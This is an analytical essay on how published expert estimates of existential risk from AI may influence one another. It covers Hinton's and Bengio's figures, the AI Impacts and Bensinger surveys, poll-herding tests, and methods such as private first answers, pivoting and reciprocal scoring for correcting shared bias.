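Hinton has been unusually open about how other people's views affect his own. In June 2024, at a question-and-answer session with METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, he said he thought the risk of an existential catastrophe was more than 50%. He gave 10–20% after taking into account that other people thought it was lower. The higher figure is his independent impression, based on the arguments alone, and the lower is his all-things-considered estimate, which also gives weight to what others believe.

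If the people whose views he considered put the risk at 5% on average, and we take 15% as the middle of his range, he moved 35 of the 45 points from 50% towards their average, or 78% of the way. On a log-odds scale, where a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 10% to 18%, he moved about 59% of the way. Both figures are minimums because his own impression was above 50%. He moved further than participants in the experiments by Gradassi and colleagues did towards one stranger's estimate, which was reasonable because he was weighing the views of many informed colleagues.

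Averaging published figures can give a distorted result when some people have adjusted their estimates toward other people's and some haven't. Suppose Hinton's own impression is 50%, but he defers partly to four colleagues and says 15%, while each of them says 5% without adjusting. The average is 7%, compared with 14% if Hinton had given his own impression, because his colleagues' opinions count once in their own answers and again in his. If all five had adjusted in the same way and each had said 14%, the average would also have been 14%. A list of names and numbers rarely shows who has adjusted.

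Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, reached his figure differently. In July 2023 he said he got a probability of around 20% that AI turns out catastrophic by combining several estimates. These included a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level abilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI or people would then turn it against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying those two gives more than 25%, so his other estimates must have lowered the result by at least a fifth.

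Bengio broke his 20% estimate into parts, so readers can change one part and recalculate, which they can't do with Hinton's 10–20%. A reader who thinks human-level AI within a decade is only 20% likely can replace Bengio's 50% with that figure, keep everything else and get 8%. Breaking an estimate into parts doesn't make it independent, though, because colleagues' forecasts may have influenced Bengio's 50%.

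Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 shows how published figures can shape later ones. In *The Precipice* (2020), he started from the expert community's view that AI had about a one in two chance of outperforming people at almost every task this century. His final figure implies about a one in five chance that such AI would then lead to catastrophe. So one of the two probabilities behind his estimate came from other people. AI Impacts had found a similar view in its 2016 survey, in which researchers collectively gave a 50% chance of such AI by 2061, according to Portfolio. If Ord's 10% influenced a researcher who answered the 2023 survey, earlier survey respondents would have indirectly influenced her too.

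### Whom people say they defer to

In October 2022 the researcher Sam Clarke asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong whose views on AI timelines (when highly capable AI will arrive) they relied on most, second most and third most. Ninety-one people replied. The two most common answers were the respondent's own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written a long report forecasting when such AI would become affordable. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Christiano, Karnofsky, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, each named about twice as often as anyone further down the list.

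This is the kind of centralised influence Becker and colleagues created in their star networks, though several people share the centre. The sample was small, and because anyone could take part, people who think a lot about deference may have been more likely to reply. Clarke also counted names but did not measure how far respondents moved towards the views of the people they named.

Someone who relies on Cotra for timelines may still judge for themselves how dangerous AI will be. Suppose three readers all take from her a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives within 20 years, but put the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe at 5%, 10% and 40%. Their overall estimates of catastrophe are 2.5%, 5% and 20%. These differ widely, but if the right chance of arrival were 25%, all three would be twice too high.

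The four people behind Cotra also appear on the public list, with p(doom) figures of 50%, 10–90%, more than 95% and 70–80%. People who defer to Yudkowsky would reach different estimates from people who defer to Christiano. Deference could therefore produce several clusters of opinion, each of which looks like a group of people who reached the same view independently.

### Sixteen years of similar medians

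Long before most of these figures were published, participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 from several causes. Their median for superintelligent AI was 5%. AI Impacts has since run four surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and their medians have been similar. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives the medians for 2016 to 2023.

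| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2008 | Conference participants | Extinction caused by superintelligent AI by 2100 | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors from two venues | Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors from two venues | The same extremely bad outcome | 5% |
| | | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
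| | | The same, through people failing to control AI | 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | Extremely bad outcome | 5% |
| | | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| | | The same, through people failing to control AI | 10% |
| | | Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors from six venues | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |

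The sample sizes are for whole surveys. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of the three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment, and everyone also answered the question about extremely bad outcomes.

Of the two means cited for 2023, 16.2% is for extinction or disempowerment with no deadline, and 14.4% is for the same outcome within 100 years. Only the first can be compared with the 18.3% mean that Portfolio reports for the question with no deadline in the latest survey. The mean for all three versions of the question together in that survey was 18.2%.

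The share of invited researchers who responded fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in the latest round. According to Portfolio, employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

### Shared evidence, copying or round numbers?

Researchers in 2016 and 2023 might have given similar medians because they considered the same evidence. But the evidence changed a great deal between those years. The date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2061 to 2047, while the median risk stayed at 5%. The risk question had no deadline, so AI could arrive sooner without being more dangerous, and progress in safety research might have offset worrying developments. Still, if shared evidence were the main explanation, we would expect the median to respond at least a little to several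 years of startling progress in AI.

Copying could explain the later estimates but not the first ones. Participants in the 2008 Oxford survey had few estimates to copy, and AI Impacts had not yet published a survey when it collected answers in 2016. By 2023 its 5% figure was well known. Its invitations also link to earlier surveys, and in 2023 one link led to a page on the 2022 results. AI Impacts says that extinction risk only comes up some way down that page, so few people probably read that far before answering.

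The 2023 survey contains some direct evidence against copying. AI Impacts asked how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who chose "very little" or "a little" had at most discussed the subject a few times, and they are the least likely to know what Ord or Hinton thinks. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. That year AI Impacts also invited authors from six venues instead of two, which reduced the share who could remember an earlier survey, and the answers hardly changed.

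The comparison is weaker because people tend to answer in round numbers. If most choose 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, the median is almost always one of those numbers. If 51 out of 100 people answer 5% and the other 49 answer 10%, the median is 5%. If two people then switch from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, though the mean rises by only 0.1 percentage points. A group in which 20% of people answer 10% or more can have the same 5% median as one in which 49% do. The people who had thought little about the subject could therefore have been noticeably less worried than the rest and still had the same median.

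In the latest survey, the median for the question with no deadline was twice the 2023 figure, while the mean rose by about an eighth. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, compared with between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the question. A headline saying that researchers' estimate had doubled would be correct about the median, but opinion may have moved much less.

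The wording of the question shifts the median as much as a year of news does. In 2022 and 2023, researchers gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment caused by people failing to control AI, but only 5% for the same outcome from any AI advance, even though the second risk includes the first. AI Impacts assigned people to the versions at random, so the wording caused the difference. The narrower wording may have led people to think of a particular way that things could go wrong.

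AI Impacts doubts that rounding or unfamiliarity with probabilities explains the 5% itself. Someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%. That is a fair reply to the claim that respondents meant tiny probabilities, but it doesn't rule out people using 5% to mean "unlikely but worth taking seriously". The Oxford participants may have done this in 2008, when they also gave a median of 5% for extinction caused by weapons built with molecular nanotechnology.

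*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* concludes that language models, too, probably echo published expert polls. Repeating only the best-known survey result would have produced 5%, but the models' median was 10%. That matches the survey AI Impacts published in September 2026, which probably came out too late for most of the 241 models to have learned from it. The 10% may instead come from people such as Ord, from a mixture of low and high figures, or from a preference for round numbers in the training text. People who ask a chatbot about AI risk may now hear 10% and take it as another opinion.

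### A survey that followed an argument

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran a survey that raised the question of influence more directly. He had been arguing on the Effective Altruism Forum with someone who gave low odds to certain AI disasters, and he wanted to know what researchers thought. In May he sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, and 44 replied.

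Bensinger asked two questions about how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for a loss caused by too little technical safety research and 30% for one caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. Bensinger warned that people who had followed the forum argument might have been anchored by it, or might have given higher answers because they knew he thought the risk was high.

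Anchoring is a less likely reason for the high answers because the number we know Bensinger quoted in the argument was 10%. It came from his old prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put the risk above 10%. (Of the 19 researchers he could use to check the prediction, 11, or 58%, answered above 10%.) Anchoring on 10% would have lowered the medians, which were 20% and 30%. If the discussion did raise the answers, it more likely did so through its arguments or through a wish to agree with Bensinger.

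At about the same time, Clarke and two colleagues ran a similar survey of 75 researchers, the one with the long list of probabilities to choose from. Its median for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%. Clarke's question also covered deliberate misuse, so its answers ought to have been higher than those to Bensinger's second question. One reason they weren't is that MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who gave an affiliation in Bensinger's survey, but 1 of 43 in Clarke's. The median for MIRI staff on Bensinger's second question was 70%. Without them and the people who gave no affiliation, the median was still 26%. The remaining gap could come from the forum argument, differences between the people invited, Clarke's list of options or the questions themselves, and the two surveys can't show how much each contributed.

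The discussion of Bensinger's results also produced rare first-hand accounts of social pressure. In a survey the year before, one participant had felt uneasy about giving 65% to things they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%, but gave their real estimate anyway. They also said they had noticed themselves unintentionally giving lower probabilities than usual for advanced AI arriving within ten years when they talked to people who might be put off by high ones.

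Before the results appeared, another participant predicted that the median answer to the first question would be 10%. Their own answer was 20%, which turned out to be the median. They had wrongly assumed that most other people were less worried than they were. The most worried participants in the persuasion tournament made the opposite mistake.

Bensinger suggested that influence can also affect who publishes an estimate. If the first person to publish one is an optimist, other optimists may feel encouraged to publish theirs and pessimists may keep quiet. The published figures would then cluster at the low end without anyone changing their mind. The compiler of the database of estimates noted that Bensinger's survey gave roughly the fourth-highest result out of about 15, which fits the idea that worried people had been reluctant to give public figures. But three earlier surveys were also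 anonymous, which should have made it easier for worried people to answer frankly, and their results were lower than Bensinger's.

### Telling people what experts think

To measure the influence of published figures, researchers would have to show them to some people and not to others. Plous ran a similar experiment in his survey on nuclear war, but with arbitrary numbers instead of experts' estimates.

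Studies of public opinion on AI have mostly tested messages rather than numerical estimates. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed people in the United States and Britain randomly assigned headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. But we can't infer from a rise in concern how far someone with a p(doom) of 2% would move after reading that experts say 10%.

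*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a survey at Harvard, came closer by asking for probabilities before and after a public event on AI risk, using a version of the AI Impacts question. Even before the event, the audience's mean was 50.5%, three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023, and the median answer fell in the 40–60% range. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the researchers had also added a note about AI development being "unimpeded" to the question. Comparing answers before and after an event can show whether opinion changed, but not whether a speaker's number, the arguments or the other people in the room changed it, unless a similar group misses the part in question.

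AI Impacts, Bensinger, Clarke and the organisers of the persuasion tournament did not randomly show published p(doom) figures to some AI experts and withhold them from others. AI Impacts randomly assigned different wordings, and in 2022 it varied the logos and affiliations on its invitations to see whether more people would reply, but neither test involved other people's estimates. Their results therefore can't show how much a published figure changes an expert's estimate.

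The mean for the question with no deadline rose from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3% in the latest survey. Researchers moving towards a published 10% can't account for that rise. If they had moved 30% of the way and nothing else had changed, the mean would have fallen to 14.3%. Moving about 6% of the way towards a published 50% could account for it, but the rise might equally reflect new evidence about AI, or a change in who answered as the response rate fell.

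A quarter of the answers in the latest survey were 1% or lower, according to Hanania. Someone who gives a published 10% a weight of 0.3 can't end up below 3%, even if their own estimate was zero. Anyone who had seen the 10% and still answered 1% or lower must have given it a weight of at most 0.1. So about a quarter of the respondents either hadn't seen such a figure or largely ignored it.

That conclusion assumes that people average percentages. If they average log odds instead, a researcher who started at 0.1% and moved halfway towards 10% would end up at about 1%. Someone else's number would have raised her estimate tenfold, but she would still be among the least worried quarter.

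## How can herding be detected and reduced when no outcome will settle the question?

Analysts can detect herding in opinion polls without an election result, because chance alone should make polls disagree. Suppose a race is exactly tied and a pollster interviews 863 randomly chosen voters, the average number for swing-state polls before the 2024 US presidential election. The standard error of one candidate's share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 863), or 1.7 percentage points. One candidate's gain is the other's loss, so the standard error of the lead is twice as large, 3.4 points. About one poll in seven should therefore show a lead of more than 5 points.

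NBC10 Boston's *A lot of state poll results show ties* (2024) reports this test for 321 polls in seven swing states. About 32 should have shown a lead of more than 5 points, but only 9 did. If the polls were independent, the chance of seeing so few would be less than 1 in 100,000. Exact ties made up 21% of the polls, about twice the expected 11%. Random sampling gives only the minimum spread. Pollsters also find and weight respondents in different ways, and not every state was tied, so the results should have varied even more.

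### Why a narrow spread doesn't prove copying

Some pollsters may have adjusted results that were out of line with other polls. But NBC10 Boston thought it more likely that pollsters had narrowed the spread independently, by weighting respondents according to how they voted in the previous election.

Suppose half the voters backed each party at the last election and 95% of each half will vote the same way again. By chance, a poll may reach too many of one party's past voters and show that party ahead. Weighting the answers so that both groups count equally removes this error, leaving only random variation in how many switchers the poll reaches. The standard error of the lead falls from 3.4 points to 1.5, and leads of more than 5 points become so rare that 9 in 321 polls would be more than chance should produce.

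The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) found no evidence of herding in its tests and concluded that pollsters' wider use of political variables had probably reduced the spread. Wang (2024) had warned on election day, in *Herding, or judgment?*, that people can mistake reweighting for herding.

State-level presidential polls were also fairly accurate. They missed the final margin by 3.0 points on average, their smallest error in a presidential year since 1944. But polls taken in the last two weeks, across all contests, overstated the Democrats' margin by an average of 2.7 points, so many pollsters shared an error whether or not any had copied each other.

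### Looking for copies of a published p(doom)

The polling test depends on a minimum spread calculated from the number of people each pollster interviews. A p(doom) estimate has no sample size, so it has no such minimum. Two researchers who have carefully weighed the same evidence may both honestly say 10%. Close agreement alone therefore doesn't show herding, and detecting it requires less direct evidence.

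The order in which estimates appeared can help detect herding, since an estimate can only influence people who answer later. A researcher could collect dated statements and check whether people moved towards a figure after it was published. This requires the original dates, which lists of p(doom) figures don't always include. The researcher would also have to allow for news, because a new AI model may change many people's minds in the same month.

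Clustering around a published estimate is another sign of herding, though people also cluster on round numbers because they like them. Suppose that in one survey 10% of respondents answer "10%" and another 10% answer "20%". A famous researcher then publishes an estimate of 10%, and in the next survey 18% answer "10%" and 11% answer "20%". If respondents had simply become more worried, we would not expect nearly all the growth to be at the published number. The evidence would be stronger if the researcher had published an unusual figure such as 17% and dozens of people then gave it, because it would be hard to believe they had all chosen it independently.

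Researchers can also ask people, after they have answered, which published figures they remember. Those who remember a 10% estimate may be more likely to give 10% as their own answer. However, people who remember such figures probably follow the subject more closely and may have other reasons for their answers, and people who have forgotten a figure may still be influenced by it.

Asking forecasters for the steps behind their estimates can also reveal herding. Suppose some researchers put the chance that very capable AI arrives this century at 80% and others at 20%, and some put the chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe at 50% and others at 12.5%. If the two opinions are unrelated, the four combinations give totals of 40%, 10%, 10% and 2.5%. If everyone's total is 10%, those who gave a high figure for one step must have given a low figure for the other, as they would if they had started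 from 10% and worked backwards. This check can mislead too. Pollsters in 2024 agreed closely on the overall result while their estimates of the Hispanic vote margin differed by as much as 20 points, yet AAPOR found no herding.

### Showing experts different figures

An experiment could directly measure how published estimates influence experts. It would randomly divide experts into three groups and ask them all the same question, with the same outcome and deadline. The first group would see no figure. The second would read that a quarter of AI researchers in a recent survey gave 1% or less, and the third that a quarter gave 25% or more. Both statements are true of the survey AI Impacts published in September 2026, so the organisers wouldn't have to deceive anyone. Because both figures come from the same source, the effect of the number would not be mixed up with the effect of the source's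 reputation. Everyone could see the full results afterwards.

The difference between the second and third groups would show how far the figures had moved their estimates apart. Comparing each with the first group would show whether a high figure shifts estimates more than a low one, as Jayles and colleagues found with other quantities.

The experiment would need a lot of experts, because their estimates vary so much. The analysis is easier in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), since p(doom) figures are lopsided on the ordinary scale. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

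2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (shift)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). With an assumed standard deviation of 2.5 and a shift of 0.5, each group needs about 390 people. A shift of 0.5 would turn an estimate of 5% into 8%, or 1% into 1.6%.

The assumed standard deviation is realistic. The 25th and 75th percentiles of the answers to the AI Impacts survey, 1% and 25%, are 3.5 apart in log odds. If the answers followed a bell curve on that scale, their standard deviation would be about 2.6. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have no log odds, so the organisers would have to decide in advance how to treat them.

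Three groups of 390 make 1,170 people, about three quarters of the 1,580 who answered the whole AI Impacts survey. Small surveys can reliably detect only very large effects. If Bensinger had split his 44 respondents into two groups, he could have reliably detected only a shift at least as large as one from 5% to 30%.

The low and high figures are 3.5 apart, so a difference of 0.5 between the two groups' answers would be 14% of that distance. That is close to the anchoring index of 0.13 for the Toronto lakes, one of the weaker anchoring effects. If the figures influenced answers as strongly as the wheel of fortune did, with an index of 0.36, about 60 people per group would be enough.

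Like the persuasion tournament, the experiment would miss the influence of estimates people had read years earlier. It also could not show which group was closest to the truth.

### A private answer first

Organisers can't undo the influence of what people have already read, but they can stop respondents influencing each other by collecting everyone's answers privately before sharing any. Da and Huang's study of blind earnings forecasts supports this practice, as does Frey and van de Rijt's study of people who voted in turn and could see earlier votes.

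Metaculus, a forecasting website, publishes a Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. It hides this figure from everyone for a while after a question opens, to avoid giving "inordinate weight" to the first few predictions, which may bias later ones. Users can also hide it in their settings.

Hiding the Community Prediction for an initial period works less well for extinction than for next month's election. A question about 2100 may stay open for decades, so most people who answer it will arrive after the hidden period ends. Metaculus also counts only each person's most recent forecast, so once early users have seen the Community Prediction and revised, their independent answers no longer contribute to it. A site could solve the second problem by hiding the median from each user until that user had answered, then publishing the average of everyone's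 first answers beside the current Community Prediction.

A survey can also ask for both an independent impression and an all-things-considered estimate. The first question would be "Going only by the arguments and evidence you know, and setting aside what other people conclude, how likely is this outcome?" The second would ask for the all-things-considered estimate. Hinton volunteered both figures, but few people do.

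Someone who plans to average the estimates of a hundred experts should use their impressions, to avoid counting well-known views more than once. Someone who can consult only one expert should usually ask for that expert's all-things-considered estimate. Five researchers might all give all-things-considered estimates between 8% and 12% while their impressions ranged from 1% to 40%, and a survey that asked only for the former would not reveal that disagreement.

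People can't easily subtract an influence they haven't noticed. A researcher who first learned about AI risk from a book that put it at 10% may sincerely report 10% as her own impression. The gap between people's own impressions and their overall estimates therefore shows only the deference they know about.

### Asking people to predict the other answers

When people have seen much of the same evidence, asking them to predict each other's answers can help separate that shared evidence from what each person knows individually. MIT News describes a 2017 method by Prelec, McCoy and Seung that applies this idea to yes-or-no questions. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and what share of others would say yes. Philadelphia is better known than Harrisburg, the actual capital.

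Suppose 65% of people answer yes to a question and predict that 80% will agree. The other 35% know that the right answer is no but realise that it isn't widely known, so they predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is 76.5% yes and 23.5% no. Because 35% actually say no, that answer is more popular than people expected, and the method chooses it over the majority's answer. In the researchers' tests, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote, according to The Next Web.

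*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), by Palley and Soll, extends the idea to numerical estimates. Suppose everyone in a large group has read the same report, which points to a p(doom) of 10%. Each person also has private evidence, which is unbiased and as informative as the report, so their best estimate is halfway between the two. Three typical members might look like this:

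| Person | Private evidence points to | Own estimate | Prediction of the others' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1% | 5.5% | 7.75% |
| Ben | 4% | 7% | 8.5% |
| Cleo | 7% | 8.5% | 9.25% |
| Mean | 4% | 7% | 8.5% |

To predict the others' average estimate, Ben reasons that they have read the same report. He can't see their private evidence, but it should average out near the truth, and his best guess at the truth is his own estimate of 7%. So he predicts 8.5%, the midpoint between 10% and 7%.

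If we could see everyone's private evidence, it would far outweigh a single report, and we would estimate about 4%. But the average answer is 7%, because everybody has counted the report, and it stays at 7% however many people we ask. The average prediction is 8.5%, even closer to the report. The step from 8.5% to 7% therefore points away from the shared evidence, and Palley and Soll's method, called pivoting, continues in that direction. The simplest version, the minimal pivot, adds one more step of the same size:

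minimal pivot = 2 × average answer − average prediction = 14% − 8.5% = 5.5%

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes adding two steps:

neutral pivot = 3 × average answer − 2 × average prediction = 21% − 17% = 4%

Here the neutral pivot removes all of the bias. It would have removed only part of the bias if people had given the report more weight than their private evidence. Rilling proves that, in a large crowd that fits the model, two steps is the largest correction that never has a higher expected squared error than the simple average.

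He then compared the methods on data from twelve earlier experiments. In one, everybody saw the same flips of a biased coin, some also saw flips of their own, and all estimated the chance of heads. The simple average had a typical error of 12.8 points, the minimal pivot 10.7 and the neutral pivot 9.4. The neutral pivot beat the simple average in all twelve experiments, although two of the gains could easily have been due to chance and the gain on basketball results was tiny.

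These methods are harder to trust with p(doom). The online appendix by Palley and Soll reports that the minimal pivot helped most when a coin's true chance of heads was near 50% and less when it was near 0 or 100%, and most p(doom) figures are small. The calculation also requires people to have a fair idea of what others think. The most worried participants in the persuasion tournament overestimated how worried others were. If Ada, Ben and Cleo made the same mistake and predicted an average of 12%, the neutral pivot would be −3%. Rilling replaces impossible results with the nearest possible one, which here would be a p(doom) of zero.

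Pivoting also cannot recover information that people have kept to themselves. If everyone abandons their private evidence, answers 10% and predicts that the others will too, the answers match the predictions, so pivoting makes no adjustment and the result is 10%. The method therefore works best on answers people gave before they saw anyone else's. Even if nobody trusts the corrected estimate, asking experts to predict each other's answers shows whether they are wrong about each other's views.

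### Paying forecasters to match another group

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out and tests the method that the persuasion tournament used to reward forecasts for 2100. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. Forecasters who expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth can best match its median by working hard too.

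Karger and colleagues recognise that people could match on answers that took little work. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three agree. They could all answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick web search or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody gains by switching alone. If Anna always works hard, the others know it, and all three believe hard work leads to the same number, then 500 million is the only one of these answers they can all settle on. On AI risk, a quick search turns up 10%, so that is the easy answer people are most likely to match on.

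Hard work may not solve this problem when everyone knows the same figure. Suppose Ben enters such a tournament and cares only about the prize. His own estimate is 7%, but he expects the others' estimates to average 8.5%, so he should answer 8.5%. If he thinks they are reasoning the same way, he should expect them to answer about 9.25%, and so on until everybody says 10%, the figure they all know. Everyone has then thought carefully and still discarded what only they knew. If Ben and the others cared about the truth as much as the prize, he would answer 8%.

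This result doesn't arise in the mathematical model of Karger and colleagues because its forecasters have no shared evidence, so each person's own estimate is also their best guess of the others' average. But they discuss a forecaster who has read an article in an uncommon language and would do better to ignore it if nobody on the other team knew about it. Their remedy is large teams that share information freely. If each of the other team's 50 members has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that none of them finds it is only 0.5%. This doesn't help with a judgement that is hard to pass on, such as a researcher's sense of how much a laboratory result matters.

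They tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten short-term outcomes in June 2021, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of prize:

| Prize | Median error compared with the control group's average |
|---|---|
| For accuracy | −0.53 |
| For matching a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 |
| By lottery (control) | −0.34 |

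Errors are measured in standard deviations, and more negative numbers mean smaller errors. People paid for matching superforecasters' forecasts were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than the control group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. But the superforecasters in this study earned prizes for accuracy, so the matching group was trying to match people who had a financial reason to be accurate. When the question is about extinction, neither the superforecasters nor the people matching them can earn a prize for being right.

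In a second study, two separate teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated in the summer of 2020 how many lives various policies would save from Covid-19. For the first four of 14 days, the forecasters worked without seeing message boards or anyone else's forecasts. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, which Karger and colleagues take as a sign that the method gives stable results. But both teams could read the same epidemiological models, which might also explain the agreement. Their combined median forecast for US deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000.

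Of the 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, but the average difference was only about 15%. So the incentive to match didn't distort this group's forecasts much, but most of the policies had no widely quoted figure to match. For p(doom), organisers could ask for an unpaid private estimate before explaining the prize, then compare it with the answer people give when money depends on matching. Any shift towards 10% would show how much the prize had influenced them.

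### What readers lose when figures stay hidden

Withholding other people's estimates protects the group's average but deprives each person of information that could improve her own estimate. If two people's estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, either person can halve her expected squared error by averaging them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging still reduces it by a quarter. Someone who never sees another estimate may also never discover that she has misread the question or overlooked a well-known argument.

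Hiding only some of the estimates could concentrate influence in fewer people. An organisation can delay publishing a survey of 1,580 researchers, but it can't stop a famous scientist from giving an estimate on television. If the survey stays hidden, the public hears mostly from the few people journalists interview and has no way to tell whether their views are typical.

Delay also makes figures out of date. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish the results of its latest survey, and until then readers had to rely on the 2023 one. Keeping results secret permanently would stop them from influencing later surveys but would also defeat the purpose of collecting them.

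Organisers can limit these drawbacks by letting respondents read arguments and evidence first, but showing them other people's probabilities only after they have given their own. The respondents' reasoning would still overlap, because they would have read the same arguments, but nobody could repeat another respondent's figure. AI Impacts could easily make part of this change by sending links to earlier surveys after people answer, instead of including them in its invitations as it has done.
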